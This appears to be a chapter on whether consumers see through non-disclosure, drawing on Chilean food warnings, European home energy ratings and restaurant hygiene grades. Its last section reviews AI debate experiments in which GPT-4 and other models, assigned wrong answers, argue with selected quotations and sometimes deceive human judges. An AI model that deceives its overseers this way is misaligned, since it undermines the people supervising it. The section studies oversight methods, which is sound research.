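Purchases changed most for cereals whose warnings surprised shoppers. If warnings had worked only by making calories more prominent, sales of cereals with expected warnings should have fallen about as much. Their short-lived drop may be roughly the effect of prominence alone.

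The surprising cereals typically had a calorie warning but no sugar warning. People already knew that most of the cereals with both warnings were high in sugar and calories, so the second warning seemed to do little harm to sales. Barahona and colleagues point out that someone who ignored shoppers' prior beliefs would conclude from these sales that shoppers dislike calorie warnings and like sugar warnings.

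The difference between the two groups might have another cause. People who buy a cereal because they think it is light presumably care more about calories than people who buy one they know is sugary, so they might react more strongly to any warning. The Act also banned selling labeled foods in schools and advertising them to children under 14. These bans are a less likely explanation, because they should have reduced sales of children's cereals most, and people probably knew that many of those were sugary.

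The survey answers rose or fell depending on which reference products the researchers mentioned, although the ranking of the cereals stayed much the same. The survey is therefore a good guide to which warnings were surprising, but it doesn't reliably measure how wrong shoppers had been, so it can't be used to calculate a share of the needed correction.

In *Identifying Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Behavior*, Araya, Elberg and colleagues (2018) recorded which products on the shelf had the new warnings and matched this to individual customers' purchases. Boxes with the warnings reached the shelves many weeks before the legal deadline, at different times for different products. Publicity about the law would have reached customers whether or not the new boxes were on the shelf, so it can't easily explain a drop in purchases that begins when the boxes arrive.

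In one study, warnings reduced demand for cereals, especially among customers of medium-low socioeconomic status. The results for chocolates and cookies were inconclusive. This fits the idea that a warning matters when it is unexpected, since few people can have thought chocolate was low in sugar. But an inconclusive result doesn't show that the warnings had no effect on demand for chocolate.

*Food Labeling Policies*, by Barahona, Otero and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, later extended the analysis to many kinds of food and again found larger responses where the warnings provided new information. Overall, sugar intake fell by 9% and calorie intake by 6%. Drinks may be a partial exception, as Barahona and colleagues suggest that shoppers were already well informed about soft drinks, which makers have long sold in diet and ordinary versions. But they also cite a before-and-after study by Taillie and colleagues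 (2020) that found a significant decline in purchases of labeled beverages.

### What a missing warning means

The law also changed what shoppers should infer when the front of a box has no warning. This is a mildly bad sign in a voluntary system but a good one when warnings are compulsory, since the cereal should then be below the limits.

Some makers reformulated their cereals to avoid the warning. Of the 55 cereals above the limit of 350 calories in 2016, 13 were below it by 2018, eight of them only just. A skeptical shopper would therefore suspect that a cereal without a warning is just under the limit. Interviews suggested that Chilean consumers didn't realize this, and Barahona and colleagues assumed in their model of the market that they didn't. Shoppers still benefited, because the reformulated cereals contained less sugar and fewer calories. In the model, the makers' responses raised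 the gain to consumers by 70%.

A missing warning can also mislead shoppers when no seller has tried to deceive them. Plain oats have more than 350 calories per 100 grams but carry no warning, because the law exempts foods without added sugar, sodium, saturated fat, honey or syrup. A shopper who concludes from the missing warning that oats are low in calories is mistaken.

### German houses

People may reason more carefully about large purchases than about a box of cereal, where a shopper loses little by misjudging. On May 1, 2014, Germany began requiring property advertisements to state a house's energy use per square meter. *The Power of Mandatory Quality Disclosure* (Frondel, Gerster and Vance, 2020) examines how this changed asking prices. The main prediction, set out in a 2016 version of the paper, was that if buyers had overestimated the efficiency of houses advertised without a rating,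 prices should fall for houses whose owners would not have disclosed voluntarily.

The data cover January 2013 to October 2015 and include asking prices from the property website ImmobilienScout24 and sale prices for houses in Berlin (replication files, Gerster, Frondel and Vance, 2019). Frondel and colleagues followed changes over time so that lasting differences between properties would not distort the result. Price cuts could still distort it, since an owner who adds a rating to an old advertisement may also be lowering the price because the house hasn't sold.

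They therefore added an instrumental variable, something that affects whether owners disclose but affects the price only through disclosure. This let them estimate the effect of disclosure among owners who disclosed only because of the law.

Owners lowered their asking prices when they disclosed the energy information, and the reduction was particularly large among those who would otherwise have withheld it. *The mandate to disclose energy performance lowers house prices* (Gerster, 2017) also reports that inefficient houses became cheaper while prices of efficient houses did not change. Before the law, sellers of inefficient houses had typically left this information out.

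This is better evidence of naivety than the fall in sales of the fattiest dressings. Prices fell on average for the houses whose owners disclosed because of the law, as they would if buyers had overestimated the quality of these houses. If buyers had correctly guessed their average quality, compulsory disclosure would have lowered the prices of the worst and raised the prices of the better ones, with little change on average.

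Two doubts remain. Asking prices reflect what owners think buyers will pay, and owners can be wrong. Also, as with the dressings, buyers may not have thought about energy use until they saw a rating.

### Renters with other ways to judge

Evidence from rented homes under the same German law points the other way. Mense (2018), *What is the Information Value of Energy Efficiency Certificates in Buildings?*, used advertisements from three large websites between July 2011 and March 2018. An energy certificate in Germany covers a whole building, so when one apartment was advertised with a certificate, Mense also knew the energy needs of apartments in that building advertised without one. Mense could therefore compare how strongly rents reflected energy needs in advertisements with and without a certificate.

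Before May 2014, rent was about 2.8 cents per square meter lower for each additional kilowatt-hour a building needed per square meter each month. The heating costs reported in advertisements rose by nearly the same amount, 2.6 cents. The relationship between rent and energy needs was much the same whether or not the advertisement included a certificate.

The more rigorous test follows the same buildings over time, using about 44,000 pairs of similar apartments. Showing a certificate changed the value of saving a kilowatt-hour by at most 0.1 cents, which could easily be chance. The upper end of the plausible range is about 0.4 cents, while a kilowatt-hour of gas cost about 5 cents. Rents rose 3 to 5 cents per square meter less where owners began to show a certificate than where they still showed none, but this too could be chance.

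Mense concludes that renters could judge energy performance by other means, such as seeing whether windows are single- or double-glazed. When Mense took the year of construction into account, the remaining link between rent and energy needs shrank from 2.8 cents to 1.2, so a building's age seems to reveal much of what the certificate would. Some advertisements also reported past heating costs, but even among those that didn't, the certificate made no clear difference.

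If so, a missing certificate did renters little harm, however naive they were about why the landlord left it out. The contrast with Frondel and colleagues' result is still puzzling, because Mense argues that buyers inspect homes more thoroughly than renters do, which should make certificates less useful to buyers. But Frondel and colleagues looked for a fall in the prices of houses whose owners had been silent, whereas Mense mainly tested whether certificates made rents more sensitive to energy needs.

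Cornago and Dressler (2018), in *Incentives to (not) Disclose Energy Performance Information in the Housing Market*, studied rental advertisements in Brussels from 2010 to 2014. Disclosure became compulsory in November 2011, but the authorities hardly enforced the rule. In 3,701 advertisements, the landlord left out the rating but gave the certificate's number, so Cornago and Dressler could find the rating in the official register.

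| Energy rating | Advertisements showing the rating | Advertisements hiding it | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 36 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 415 | 61 | 87% |
| C | 2,326 | 671 | 78% |
| D | 2,854 | 1,072 | 73% |
| E | 2,162 | 837 | 72% |
| F | 953 | 482 | 66% |
| G (worst) | 1,139 | 578 | 66% |

Landlords with better energy ratings were more likely to show them, but two thirds of those with the worst rating also showed it. Cornago and Dressler found no rent premium for showing a middling or poor rating instead of hiding it, and concluded that tenants don't rationally lower their expectations when a rating is missing.

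The study's own figures suggest that the missing premium for homes openly rated F or G is weak evidence that tenants misjudged what a hidden rating meant. If A counts as 1 and G as 7, the hidden ratings average 4.74 and all the ratings together average 4.51. A naive tenant who assumed that hidden ratings matched the overall average would have been wrong by less than a quarter of a letter, while one who assumed that every hidden rating was a G would have been wrong by more than two letters on average. Since the average hidden rating lies between D and E, a well-informed tenant had no reason to pay more for a home openly rated F or G than for one with its rating hidden.

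Landlords had another reason not to disclose ratings, since most hardly affected the rent. Allowing for the building's age, a home with a B earned about 5.2% more than one with a G, or €57 a month, but homes rated C, D or E earned no clear premium. Even the premium for a B was less than the energy savings, which Cornago and Dressler estimate at €75 to €150 a month. If tenants pay almost the same for a D as for a G, the chain of disclosure stops near the top, however skeptical tenants are of homes with no stated rating.

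### Prices that moved without new information

Other changes in the rules for energy ratings show why we should interpret before-and-after comparisons cautiously. In Flanders, sellers have had to provide a certificate with an energy score since November 2008. For *Mandatory energy efficiency disclosure policies and house prices*, Damen and van Kempen (2023) estimated scores for houses sold before and after that date, using details such as glazing and heating that estate agents had recorded separately. Efficient houses already sold for more before the law, and the certificates did not change the relationship between efficiency and price.

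In 2019, Flanders introduced letter labels based on the same score. The discount for houses rated D or F relative to those rated B then grew. Buyers could already have read the score, so the letters only made existing information easier to understand or remember. If a change of format can affect house prices, a fall in sales after a new nutrition label does not necessarily mean that shoppers had misjudged the product.

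From 2007, sellers in England and Wales had to give buyers an energy certificate, but many buyers may have received it only just before completing the purchase. A 2011 amendment required sellers to display the rating prominently in their marketing. *Do Homebuyers Value Energy Efficiency?* (Ghosh, McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2024) found that prices then rose by 3.1% for B-rated homes and fell by 1.3% for D-rated homes, relative to C-rated homes. In London, the changes were about twice as large.

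Ghosh and colleagues doubt that buyers were responding to what they had learned about heating costs. The effect was no larger in places with colder weather or higher energy bills, and buyers didn't start paying more for the efficient features described in the full certificate. They think buyers expected a good rating to help them resell the house. They also found larger effects in areas where people stay in their homes longer, which fits this explanation less well, since those buyers would resell later.

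The prices of the worst-rated homes may move further. Patras, in *Mandatory Disclosure and Housing Market Dynamics*, compared property prices on either side of the border between France and Belgium after France introduced penalties in 2021 for advertisements without energy ratings. Homes rated F or G lost up to 9% of their value, but the English and Flemish results are a reason not to attribute the whole drop to the correction of mistaken beliefs.

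### Stakes and chances to learn

The Walmart customers in Chile bought cereal 11 times a year on average, spending $25 in total. Someone buying a house may spend several hundred thousand euros and not do so again for decades. Clean Energy Wire reports that homes with the worst energy ratings in German cities sell for 35% less than those with an A. For a home that would cost €400,000 with an A, the gap is €140,000, though much of it must reflect the age and condition of the buildings.

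High stakes don't seem to be the main factor in whether people see through non-disclosure. The fall in German asking prices suggests that many house buyers did not see through missing energy ratings before the law required them, even though a house is a large purchase. Larger rewards didn't clearly help receivers in the original number game either.

People don't necessarily learn much from frequent purchases either. In Barahona and colleagues' survey, people's estimates of how much sugar each cereal contained had a correlation of 0.76 with the true amounts, but for calories the correlation was only 0.26. People can taste sugar, but they can't tell how many calories a cereal contains by eating it. The difference supports Jin and colleagues' suggestion that buyers learn what a seller's silence means mainly for qualities they discover after paying.

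By that standard, a home buyer should learn something from her heating bills, which arrive every year. But the bills also depend on the weather, the price of fuel and how warm she keeps her rooms, and she may never use what she learns. Cornago and Dressler similarly argue that tenants get too few chances to learn what undisclosed ratings tend to be, unlike the bidders in Forsythe and colleagues' laboratory auctions.

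Unlike food shoppers, house hunters can inspect what they are buying. A visitor to an apartment can look at the windows and ask how old the building is, while a shopper holding an unlabeled bottle of dressing has little evidence besides the missing label.

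## Restaurant hygiene grades

Customers can't see a restaurant's kitchen before they order. Health inspectors can, and they give the owner a result that he could show to customers or keep to himself. Los Angeles County left that choice to owners for some months in many of its cities, and Maricopa County in Arizona made voluntary disclosure its policy.

### Grade cards in Los Angeles County

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. The county's supervisors voted for grade cards a month later. From January 16, 1998, inspectors left a card after every inspection, with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and only the numerical score for anything lower. But each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide for itself whether to make restaurants display the card. Some required it at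 once and others took months. Until a city required display, its restaurants still received cards but could choose whether to show them to customers.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences to compare restaurants that had no card yet, restaurants that could choose whether to show one, and restaurants that had to show one. They followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 and measured their revenue from sales tax records. The comparison is fairly reliable because inspectors came at random times and when a city adopted the rule seemed unrelated to what its restaurants were like. The table gives the estimated effect of the cards.

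| | Display compulsory | Display optional |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection scores | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Revenue with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue with a B | +0.7% | not clearly different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | −1.0% | not clearly different from an A |
| Hospitalizations for foodborne illness | −20% | −13% |

Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene changed. Once display was compulsory, a restaurant earned about 5% more revenue with an A than with a B.

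Before 1998, any owner with a good hygiene score could have put up a homemade sign, but as far as Jin and Leslie know, none did. When every restaurant is silent, the silent ones are no worse than average, so diners who expected an average kitchen were right. Naive diners would have made the same estimate as diners who reasoned correctly about silence, so this period doesn't show that diners were naive. Revenue that didn't vary with hygiene shows that diners couldn't tell clean kitchens from dirty ones, not that they misinterpreted a missing score.

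We also can't learn much from the gains and losses after the cards arrived. Restaurants with an A gained far more than those with a C lost, perhaps because diners had been too pessimistic about kitchens in general. But kitchens may also have become cleaner, and some of the new customers may have come from restaurants that didn't have a card yet.

Diners could infer something from a missing card only in the cities where display was optional. If they had taken it as a bad sign, restaurants with a B or a C should have done worse than those with an A, whether or not they displayed their cards. The estimates point slightly in that direction, but the differences could be due to chance. Jin and Leslie suggest that the media had stressed the compulsory rule without explaining that many cities had not adopted it. Diners could then have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for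 its inspection.

This is only a guess, because Jin and Leslie had no data on what diners believed or which restaurants displayed their cards. The belief would have been reasonable at first. On an average day in the first three months of 1998, about 85% of restaurants had no card to show, so a missing card was very weak evidence of a bad grade. By the last three months only 4% had no card, which made a missing card much stronger evidence. A study that tracked diners' reactions over that year could have shown whether they noticed the change.

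### The dispute over hospitalizations

The 20% fall in hospitalizations made Jin and Leslie's study famous, and officials in many other places cited it when they proposed restaurant grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, at first accepted the finding. They were designing a randomized trial of grades for Seattle and the surrounding county and wanted to use hospitalizations as the outcome, but the numbers were so small and erratic that the trial could easily miss even a 20% fall. Los Angeles County, with millions of residents, averaged only 213 hospitalizations a year for salmonella in 1995–1999. So they reexamined the California data to see how Jin and Leslie had found an effect, and extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009.

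The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked across Southern California around 1994. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's health data start in 1995, when the outbreak was already fading, and they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, where the north had largely escaped it. Neighboring Orange County has not graded restaurants in modern times, yet its reported salmonella cases fell at least as fast:

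| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grade cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had changed its policy, although two had graded restaurants for decades. The imaginary cards appeared to cut hospitalizations for foodborne illness by about 24% to 27%, the same estimate Ho and colleagues got for the real cards in Los Angeles when they repeated the original analysis.

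They also found a flaw in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison. Their model assumed that outside Los Angeles these disorders and foodborne illnesses followed the same trend, but one was rising and the other falling. In simulations, this flaw produced false effects between 22% and 51% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. With the flaw corrected and the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory cards was zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so the cards may have prevented some illness that can't be detected in these figures.

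In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion but narrowed it. Hospitalizations in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but the fall was not statistically significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have benefited neighboring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison.

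Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the decline had begun in 1994, well before the cards. A decline caused by the cards should also have started in Los Angeles and spread outward, but Jin and Leslie's method detects it across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. By Jin and Leslie's own figures, most Los Angeles restaurants had no card for most of that quarter, which strengthens the objection. Handan-Nader and Ho also report that Jin and Leslie now consider the corrected model more trustworthy. The outbreak is a much more likely explanation than the cards, and the 20% figure should no longer count as evidence that grades prevent illness.

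Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that compared salmonella infections in the city with those in the rest of New York State. The same kind of comparison went wrong in California, so this one needs the same check for regional outbreaks.

The dispute is about health and has no bearing on what diners infer from a missing card. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results for revenue or inspection scores. But the scores are a little harder to interpret without the hospital data, which Jin and Leslie had used to show that kitchens really became cleaner. Inspectors evidently became more generous as well. After the cards arrived, a striking number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. The remaining evidence of cleaner kitchens is a 19% drop in violations that an inspector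 can't easily overlook, such as poor ventilation and damaged walls.

### Optional grades in Maricopa County

Displaying grades in Los Angeles was optional only for a while, and owners who expected it to become compulsory may have behaved differently. Maricopa County designed its scheme to be voluntary. From October 2011, inspectors arrived unannounced and began by asking the manager whether the restaurant wanted a letter grade. If the manager said yes, the county posted the grade on its website and provided a card that the restaurant could choose whether to display. If the manager said no, the website showed "not participating" instead of a letter. It still listed every violation and the grading chart, so a determined customer could work out the grade.

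Bederson and colleagues did this calculation for 65,129 routine inspections up to March 2013. Managers agreed to a grade in 58% of them. The rate had fallen slightly since the policy began, and there was no sign of unraveling. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, show what a customer could expect from any restaurant and from one that had declined a grade.

| Grade earned | Managers who agreed to a grade | Share of all inspections | Share of inspections without a posted grade |
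|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 62% | 49% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 36% |
| C or D | 30% | 9% | 14% |

A naive customer who read "not participating" would have put the chance of an A at 62%, the same as for any restaurant. The best estimate was 49%. A customer who assumed the worst, which is the right response under the theory of unraveling, would have put the chance at zero and been much further from the truth than the naive customer.

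Part of the reason is that managers had to decide before the inspection, when they didn't yet know the result. But they had a fair idea of it. A restaurant that had earned an A at its previous inspection had a 73% chance of earning another, compared with 47% for one that had earned a B. Uncertainty can't explain the oddest part of the data either. Bederson and colleagues split each grade into a stronger and a weaker half and looked at each restaurant's latest inspection:

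| | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% agreed | 67% agreed |
| B | 47% agreed | 42% agreed |
| C or D | 30% agreed | 23% agreed |

Among restaurants with a B or lower, the better ones were more willing to disclose, as one would expect. Among those with an A, restaurants with no violations were less willing to disclose than those with one to three minor violations. The restaurants with no violations also had steadier records, so they had less reason to fear an unlucky inspection.

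Grade cards were even rarer in restaurants than grades were online. A research assistant who visited 26 restaurants in one neighborhood found a card in only seven, and all seven cards showed an A. Another eight restaurants had earned an A and let the county post it online but had not put up the card, so customers who took a missing card as a sign of a low grade would have been wrong about these eight.

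### Why a clean restaurant might refuse a grade

Bederson and colleagues favor countersignaling as the explanation for why the cleanest restaurants don't disclose their grades. They take the idea from a model of job applicants by Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002). Countersignaling works when a grade is too coarse to separate the best from the merely good and customers have some other, imperfect source of information.

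Suppose a town has equal numbers of excellent, good and poor restaurants, and a diner who knew which was which would value them at 10, 8 and 2. Excellent and good restaurants both earn an A, while poor ones earn a B. Diners also read reviews, which are always favorable for excellent restaurants, always unfavorable for poor ones, and equally likely to be either for good ones. Each owner has to decide whether to show the grade before seeing the next reviews.

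Suppose that good restaurants show their A and excellent ones don't. Diners who understand this will value a restaurant with an A in the window at 8. They will value one that shows no grade at 10 if its reviews are favorable and at 2 if they are not. An excellent restaurant can count on favorable reviews, so it gets 10 by showing no grade and would get only 8 by showing its A. A good restaurant that hid its A would get 10 half the time and 2 the other half, or 6 on average, so it prefers the certain 8 from showing it. A poor restaurant gets 2 whatever it does, so none of the three types has a reason to change.

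Restaurants in this town that don't post a grade have an average value of 6, only slightly below the average of 6.7 for all restaurants. Under complete unraveling, their average would be 2. A diner who has also read the reviews can estimate a restaurant's value more accurately, because a missing grade is a very good sign at one restaurant and a very bad one at another.

Reviews contain the kind of information the model requires. Farronato and Zervas (2022), in *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, found that Yelp reviews of New York restaurants are informative about hygiene problems that customers experience directly, such as pests and food temperature, but less informative about others. They also found that demand responds to these reviews.

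The Maricopa data fit the model in some detail. Among restaurants with an A that were listed on Yelp, 46% of those that refused a grade had more than 60 reviews, compared with 23% of those that accepted one. Bederson and colleagues estimate that having more than 60 reviews was associated with a disclosure rate about 22 percentage points lower in the stronger half of the A restaurants, and about 5 points higher in the weaker half. If popular restaurants refused simply because they had no need to prove their quality, popularity should have lowered disclosure in the weaker half too.

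In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To consider the related possibility that diners treat boasting about good news as bad news. An A was hardly a distinction in Maricopa, where more than 60% of inspections produced one.

Countersignaling explains only a small part of the non-disclosure, however. The weaker A restaurants had the most to gain from showing their grade, and a third of them still declined. Bederson and colleagues can't say what drawbacks disclosure had for these owners. They mention that the owner may have been out when the inspector came, and that keeping the default of no grade took less thought. If so, much of the non-disclosure in Maricopa carried no information about hygiene, and diners were right to infer little from it.

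Bederson and colleagues had no data on customers, so we don't know whether diners did infer little from a missing grade. They doubt that many would understand a countersignal, which seems reasonable because understanding one takes more than ordinary skepticism. A diner has to work out that some owners hide bad grades, that others hide good ones, and that she can tell from the reviews which kind she is dealing with. Many receivers in the number game were not skeptical enough even though they had only the first of these to consider.

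### What people think a score means

A diner who sees an 82 in a restaurant window may not know exactly what that score means. So far we have treated a posted grade as full information, which was true in the number game because a receiver who saw a 2 knew exactly what it was worth.

Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings*, tested this with the 0-to-100 scores that San Francisco restaurants must display. In January 2020 they asked 1,149 Californians online how many restaurants in each range of scores had a high-risk violation, and paid a bonus for accurate answers. The table gives the true figures for early 2018 and the average guesses of the 379 people who received no extra information.

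| Score | Restaurants with a high-risk violation | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | 0% | 13% |
| 91–95 | 18% | 14% |
| 86–90 | 27% | 18% |
| 81–85 | 76% | 22% |
| 76–80 | 80% | 27% |
| 71–75 | 91% | 33% |

People knew that a lower score was worse but had little idea how much worse. The risk rises sharply as scores fall from the high 80s to the low 80s, but they guessed that it barely changes. They also underestimated how common good scores are, guessing that about half of restaurants scored 86 or more when 82% did. A restaurant with an 87 therefore looked respectable to them, although most others had done as well or better.

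If display were optional, a restaurant with a score of 73 might take it down. A diner might correctly infer from the owner's motives that the score was in the low 70s. But if she thought like these participants, she would still put the chance of a high-risk violation at about 33%, when it is actually 91%. A study that measured only her final opinion of the kitchen would make her look naive about silence, even though she had fully corrected for the missing score.

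It may also help explain why owners in Los Angeles didn't put up homemade signs before 1998. A sign reading "88" means little to people who don't know what other restaurants score. Jin and Leslie similarly suggest that disclosure needs a standard format before it can benefit a restaurant.

Some of the participants' ignorance is unsurprising, since only about a quarter lived in the San Francisco area and more than half had not eaten at a restaurant there in the past six months. But official explanations did not help much. Kim and Martin showed some participants the share of restaurants in each of the city's score categories, and showed others the same figures with the city's description of each category. Both groups then guessed more accurately how common good scores are, but were still far off. With the descriptions, the average guess for a score of 71 to 75 rose only from 33% to 35%. The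 guess for the best restaurants, which was already too high, also rose.

Participants nevertheless said scores would matter a great deal to them. On average, they said they would pay $25.54 for a meal at the restaurant they visit most if it scored 96 or more, and $13.22 if it scored 71 to 75. But the question was hypothetical and told them the score. Real customers in Los Angeles, who had to notice the grade card themselves, responded much less, judging by the 5% difference in revenue between an A and a B.

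### Scores and alerts on Yelp

San Francisco also provides evidence about whether people notice hygiene scores. Restaurants there displayed their scores on the premises, but people often choose a restaurant before they arrive. In 2013 Yelp added the scores to the restaurants' pages. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2018) worked with Yelp and the city and compared restaurants with low and higher scores before and after the change. Purchase intentions for those with low scores fell by 12% relative to the rest. According to The Columbian's *Yelp launches new hygiene alerts to flag restaurants in Chicago and LA*, these intentions are steps such as calling the restaurant or looking up directions, so the figure does not measure lost sales.

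Yelp then began showing a pop-up on the pages of the worst-scoring restaurants. Food Safety Magazine's *Yelp Beta Tests Poor Restaurant Inspection Alerts* (2015) quotes its heading as "Consumer Alert: Poor Food Safety Score!" Purchase intentions fell by another 9%. Later reports give slightly different figures, and Marketing Dive puts the two drops at 13% and 7%. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one, which suggests that owners cleaned up or at least prepared better for the next inspection.

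The second drop is more instructive because the score was already on the page when the alert appeared. Anyone who had read and understood the score learned little from the alert. Some people must have overlooked the score. Others may have seen a 68 and not realized how bad it was, as one would expect from Kim and Martin's results. The alert's heading addressed both problems at once, so the experiment can't separate them.

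Neither drop shows that people had misinterpreted non-disclosure. When a Yelp page had no score before 2013, the restaurant had not chosen to hide it, and nothing on the page indicated that a score was missing. But if people overlook a score that is on the page, they are unlikely to notice that a card is missing from a restaurant's window.

A user who has seen an alert on one restaurant's page may take its absence from another as a good sign, much as a Chilean shopper may trust a cereal box without a warning, but it is a weak sign. Dai and Luca's *Online Appendix for Digitizing Disclosure* puts the boundary for a low score at 70, and in early 2018 fewer than one inspection in a hundred ended with a score that low. Among restaurants that scored just above the boundary, between 71 and 75, nine in ten had a high-risk violation.

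## Judges who see only the quotations an adviser selects

Unlike a hygiene grade, which sums up a whole inspection, a quotation shows only the lines that somebody chose to copy. Since 2023, AI researchers have run experiments in which a judge must answer a question about a story she can't read. An adviser who has the story argues for one of two possible answers and supports it with quotations, which the computer marks as genuine. Half the time, the experimenters assign him the wrong answer. The researchers want to know how people could supervise AI systems that have more information than they do, but anyone who relies on a lawyer's extracts from a long contract faces a similar problem.

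The adviser can't misquote the story but can choose which parts to quote, much like the sender in the urn experiment who shows three balls out of 50. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the stories averaged 27,700 characters, and the judge could see at most 1.8% of the story in each round. A few lines in the story usually seem to support even a wrong answer.

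Unlike the urn experiment, this game lets the adviser surround the quotations with his own arguments, which nobody verifies. It also lets the judge ask questions, so she may get no answer, as well as selected quotations. Suppose she asks for any passage that contradicts the adviser's answer, and he offers none. As Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, she can't tell whether he is honest and no such passage exists, or dishonest and hiding it. Investors face the same difficulty when a manager is silent, because he may have no news.

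### One adviser, two advisers and none

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at NYU, most of them undergraduates on the debate team, who served as both advisers and judges. They also used the language model GPT-4 as an adviser. Khan and colleagues used a later version, GPT-4-Turbo, and had another copy of the model pick the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Both studies compared a single adviser with two who argued for opposite answers. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

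| Advisers | None | One | Two opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The figures for judges without an adviser are only a rough guide. Michael and colleagues had no such group, but the stories were fictional and their judges nearly always started out close to 50%. Khan and colleagues tested such a group, but on a separate set of questions.

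A second adviser helps because he can quote the passage that the first one left out. A rival in Sheth's number game couldn't do this, since each sender knew only his own number. Judges with one human adviser made more mistakes than judges with two, even though they saw more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%). The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added the single-adviser version partway through the study.

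When the single adviser was a person arguing for the wrong answer, he fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistakes judges made with one adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of him. Their sample was only about 25 mistakes, but Khan and colleagues found the same problem in 74% of a larger sample. In another 14% of their judges' wrong verdicts, the judge went along with the adviser even though he had offered no plausible evidence, which looks more like simple gullibility.

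Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because it lied clumsily enough to give itself away. Judges lost this protection when the models were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as two opposed advisers did. The judges in this test were also language models, but human judges also struggled when GPT-4-Turbo was their only adviser and argued for the wrong answer.

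Khan and colleagues also tested whether the quotations or the arguments misled judges. An AI judge that saw only quotations was more accurate than one that saw quotations and arguments, and a judge that saw only arguments did worst. So the selected quotations were still useful evidence, and the advisers' unverified arguments made wrong answers more convincing. The researchers didn't repeat this test with people.

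### Why accuracy is a poor measure of skepticism

A judge can be right as often as possible and still not be skeptical enough. If right and wrong advisers were equally common in Michael and colleagues' experiment, an overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer was therefore right about 69% of the time (88 ÷ 128). Accepting it was a better choice than rejecting it, but judges should have been only 69% sure on average. A naive judge who accepted the same answers and felt certain of them would be exactly as accurate.

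Confidence is more revealing, and judges with one human adviser were overconfident. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round she asked for. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1. Judges with one human adviser averaged −1.24, and the deductions account for no more than about 0.2 of that. They would have done roughly as well by ignoring the adviser and saying 50% every time. If they had always given 74% to the answer they preferred, they would have averaged −0.83 before deductions. Like the receivers in the urn experiment, they made these errors despite getting feedback every time.

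At least some of this overconfidence has a cause other than neglecting selection. Judges with two human advisers scored better, averaging −0.89, but they too were overconfident when more than 90% sure. Below that level they were, if anything, underconfident, while judges with one adviser were still overconfident. This contrast is the best evidence in either study that people allow too little for what a single adviser leaves out, but it is indirect, because nobody asked the judges what they thought the adviser was hiding.

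### Later experiments with human judges

More recent studies mostly agree that one adviser is worse than two, but they are less encouraging about how much either helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known facts about science and technology, such as the safety concerns about "mirror life". The adviser was Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read two opposed advisers. With one adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

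The gain is less impressive than it sounds because the group with two advisers happened to start well below 50%. It finished only nine points ahead of the other group, and with roughly a hundred people in each version, that could be chance too. The advisers also had no text to quote from, and judges saw only claims they couldn't verify, so the experiment is more about persuasion than disclosure.

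*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, with judges 60% accurate after one adviser and 70% after two. Among judges who already held mainstream scientific views, a single adviser turned 22.9% of verdicts from right to wrong, compared with 8.6% for two advisers. A single adviser can therefore leave people worse informed than before, which would happen to a fully skeptical receiver only by bad luck.

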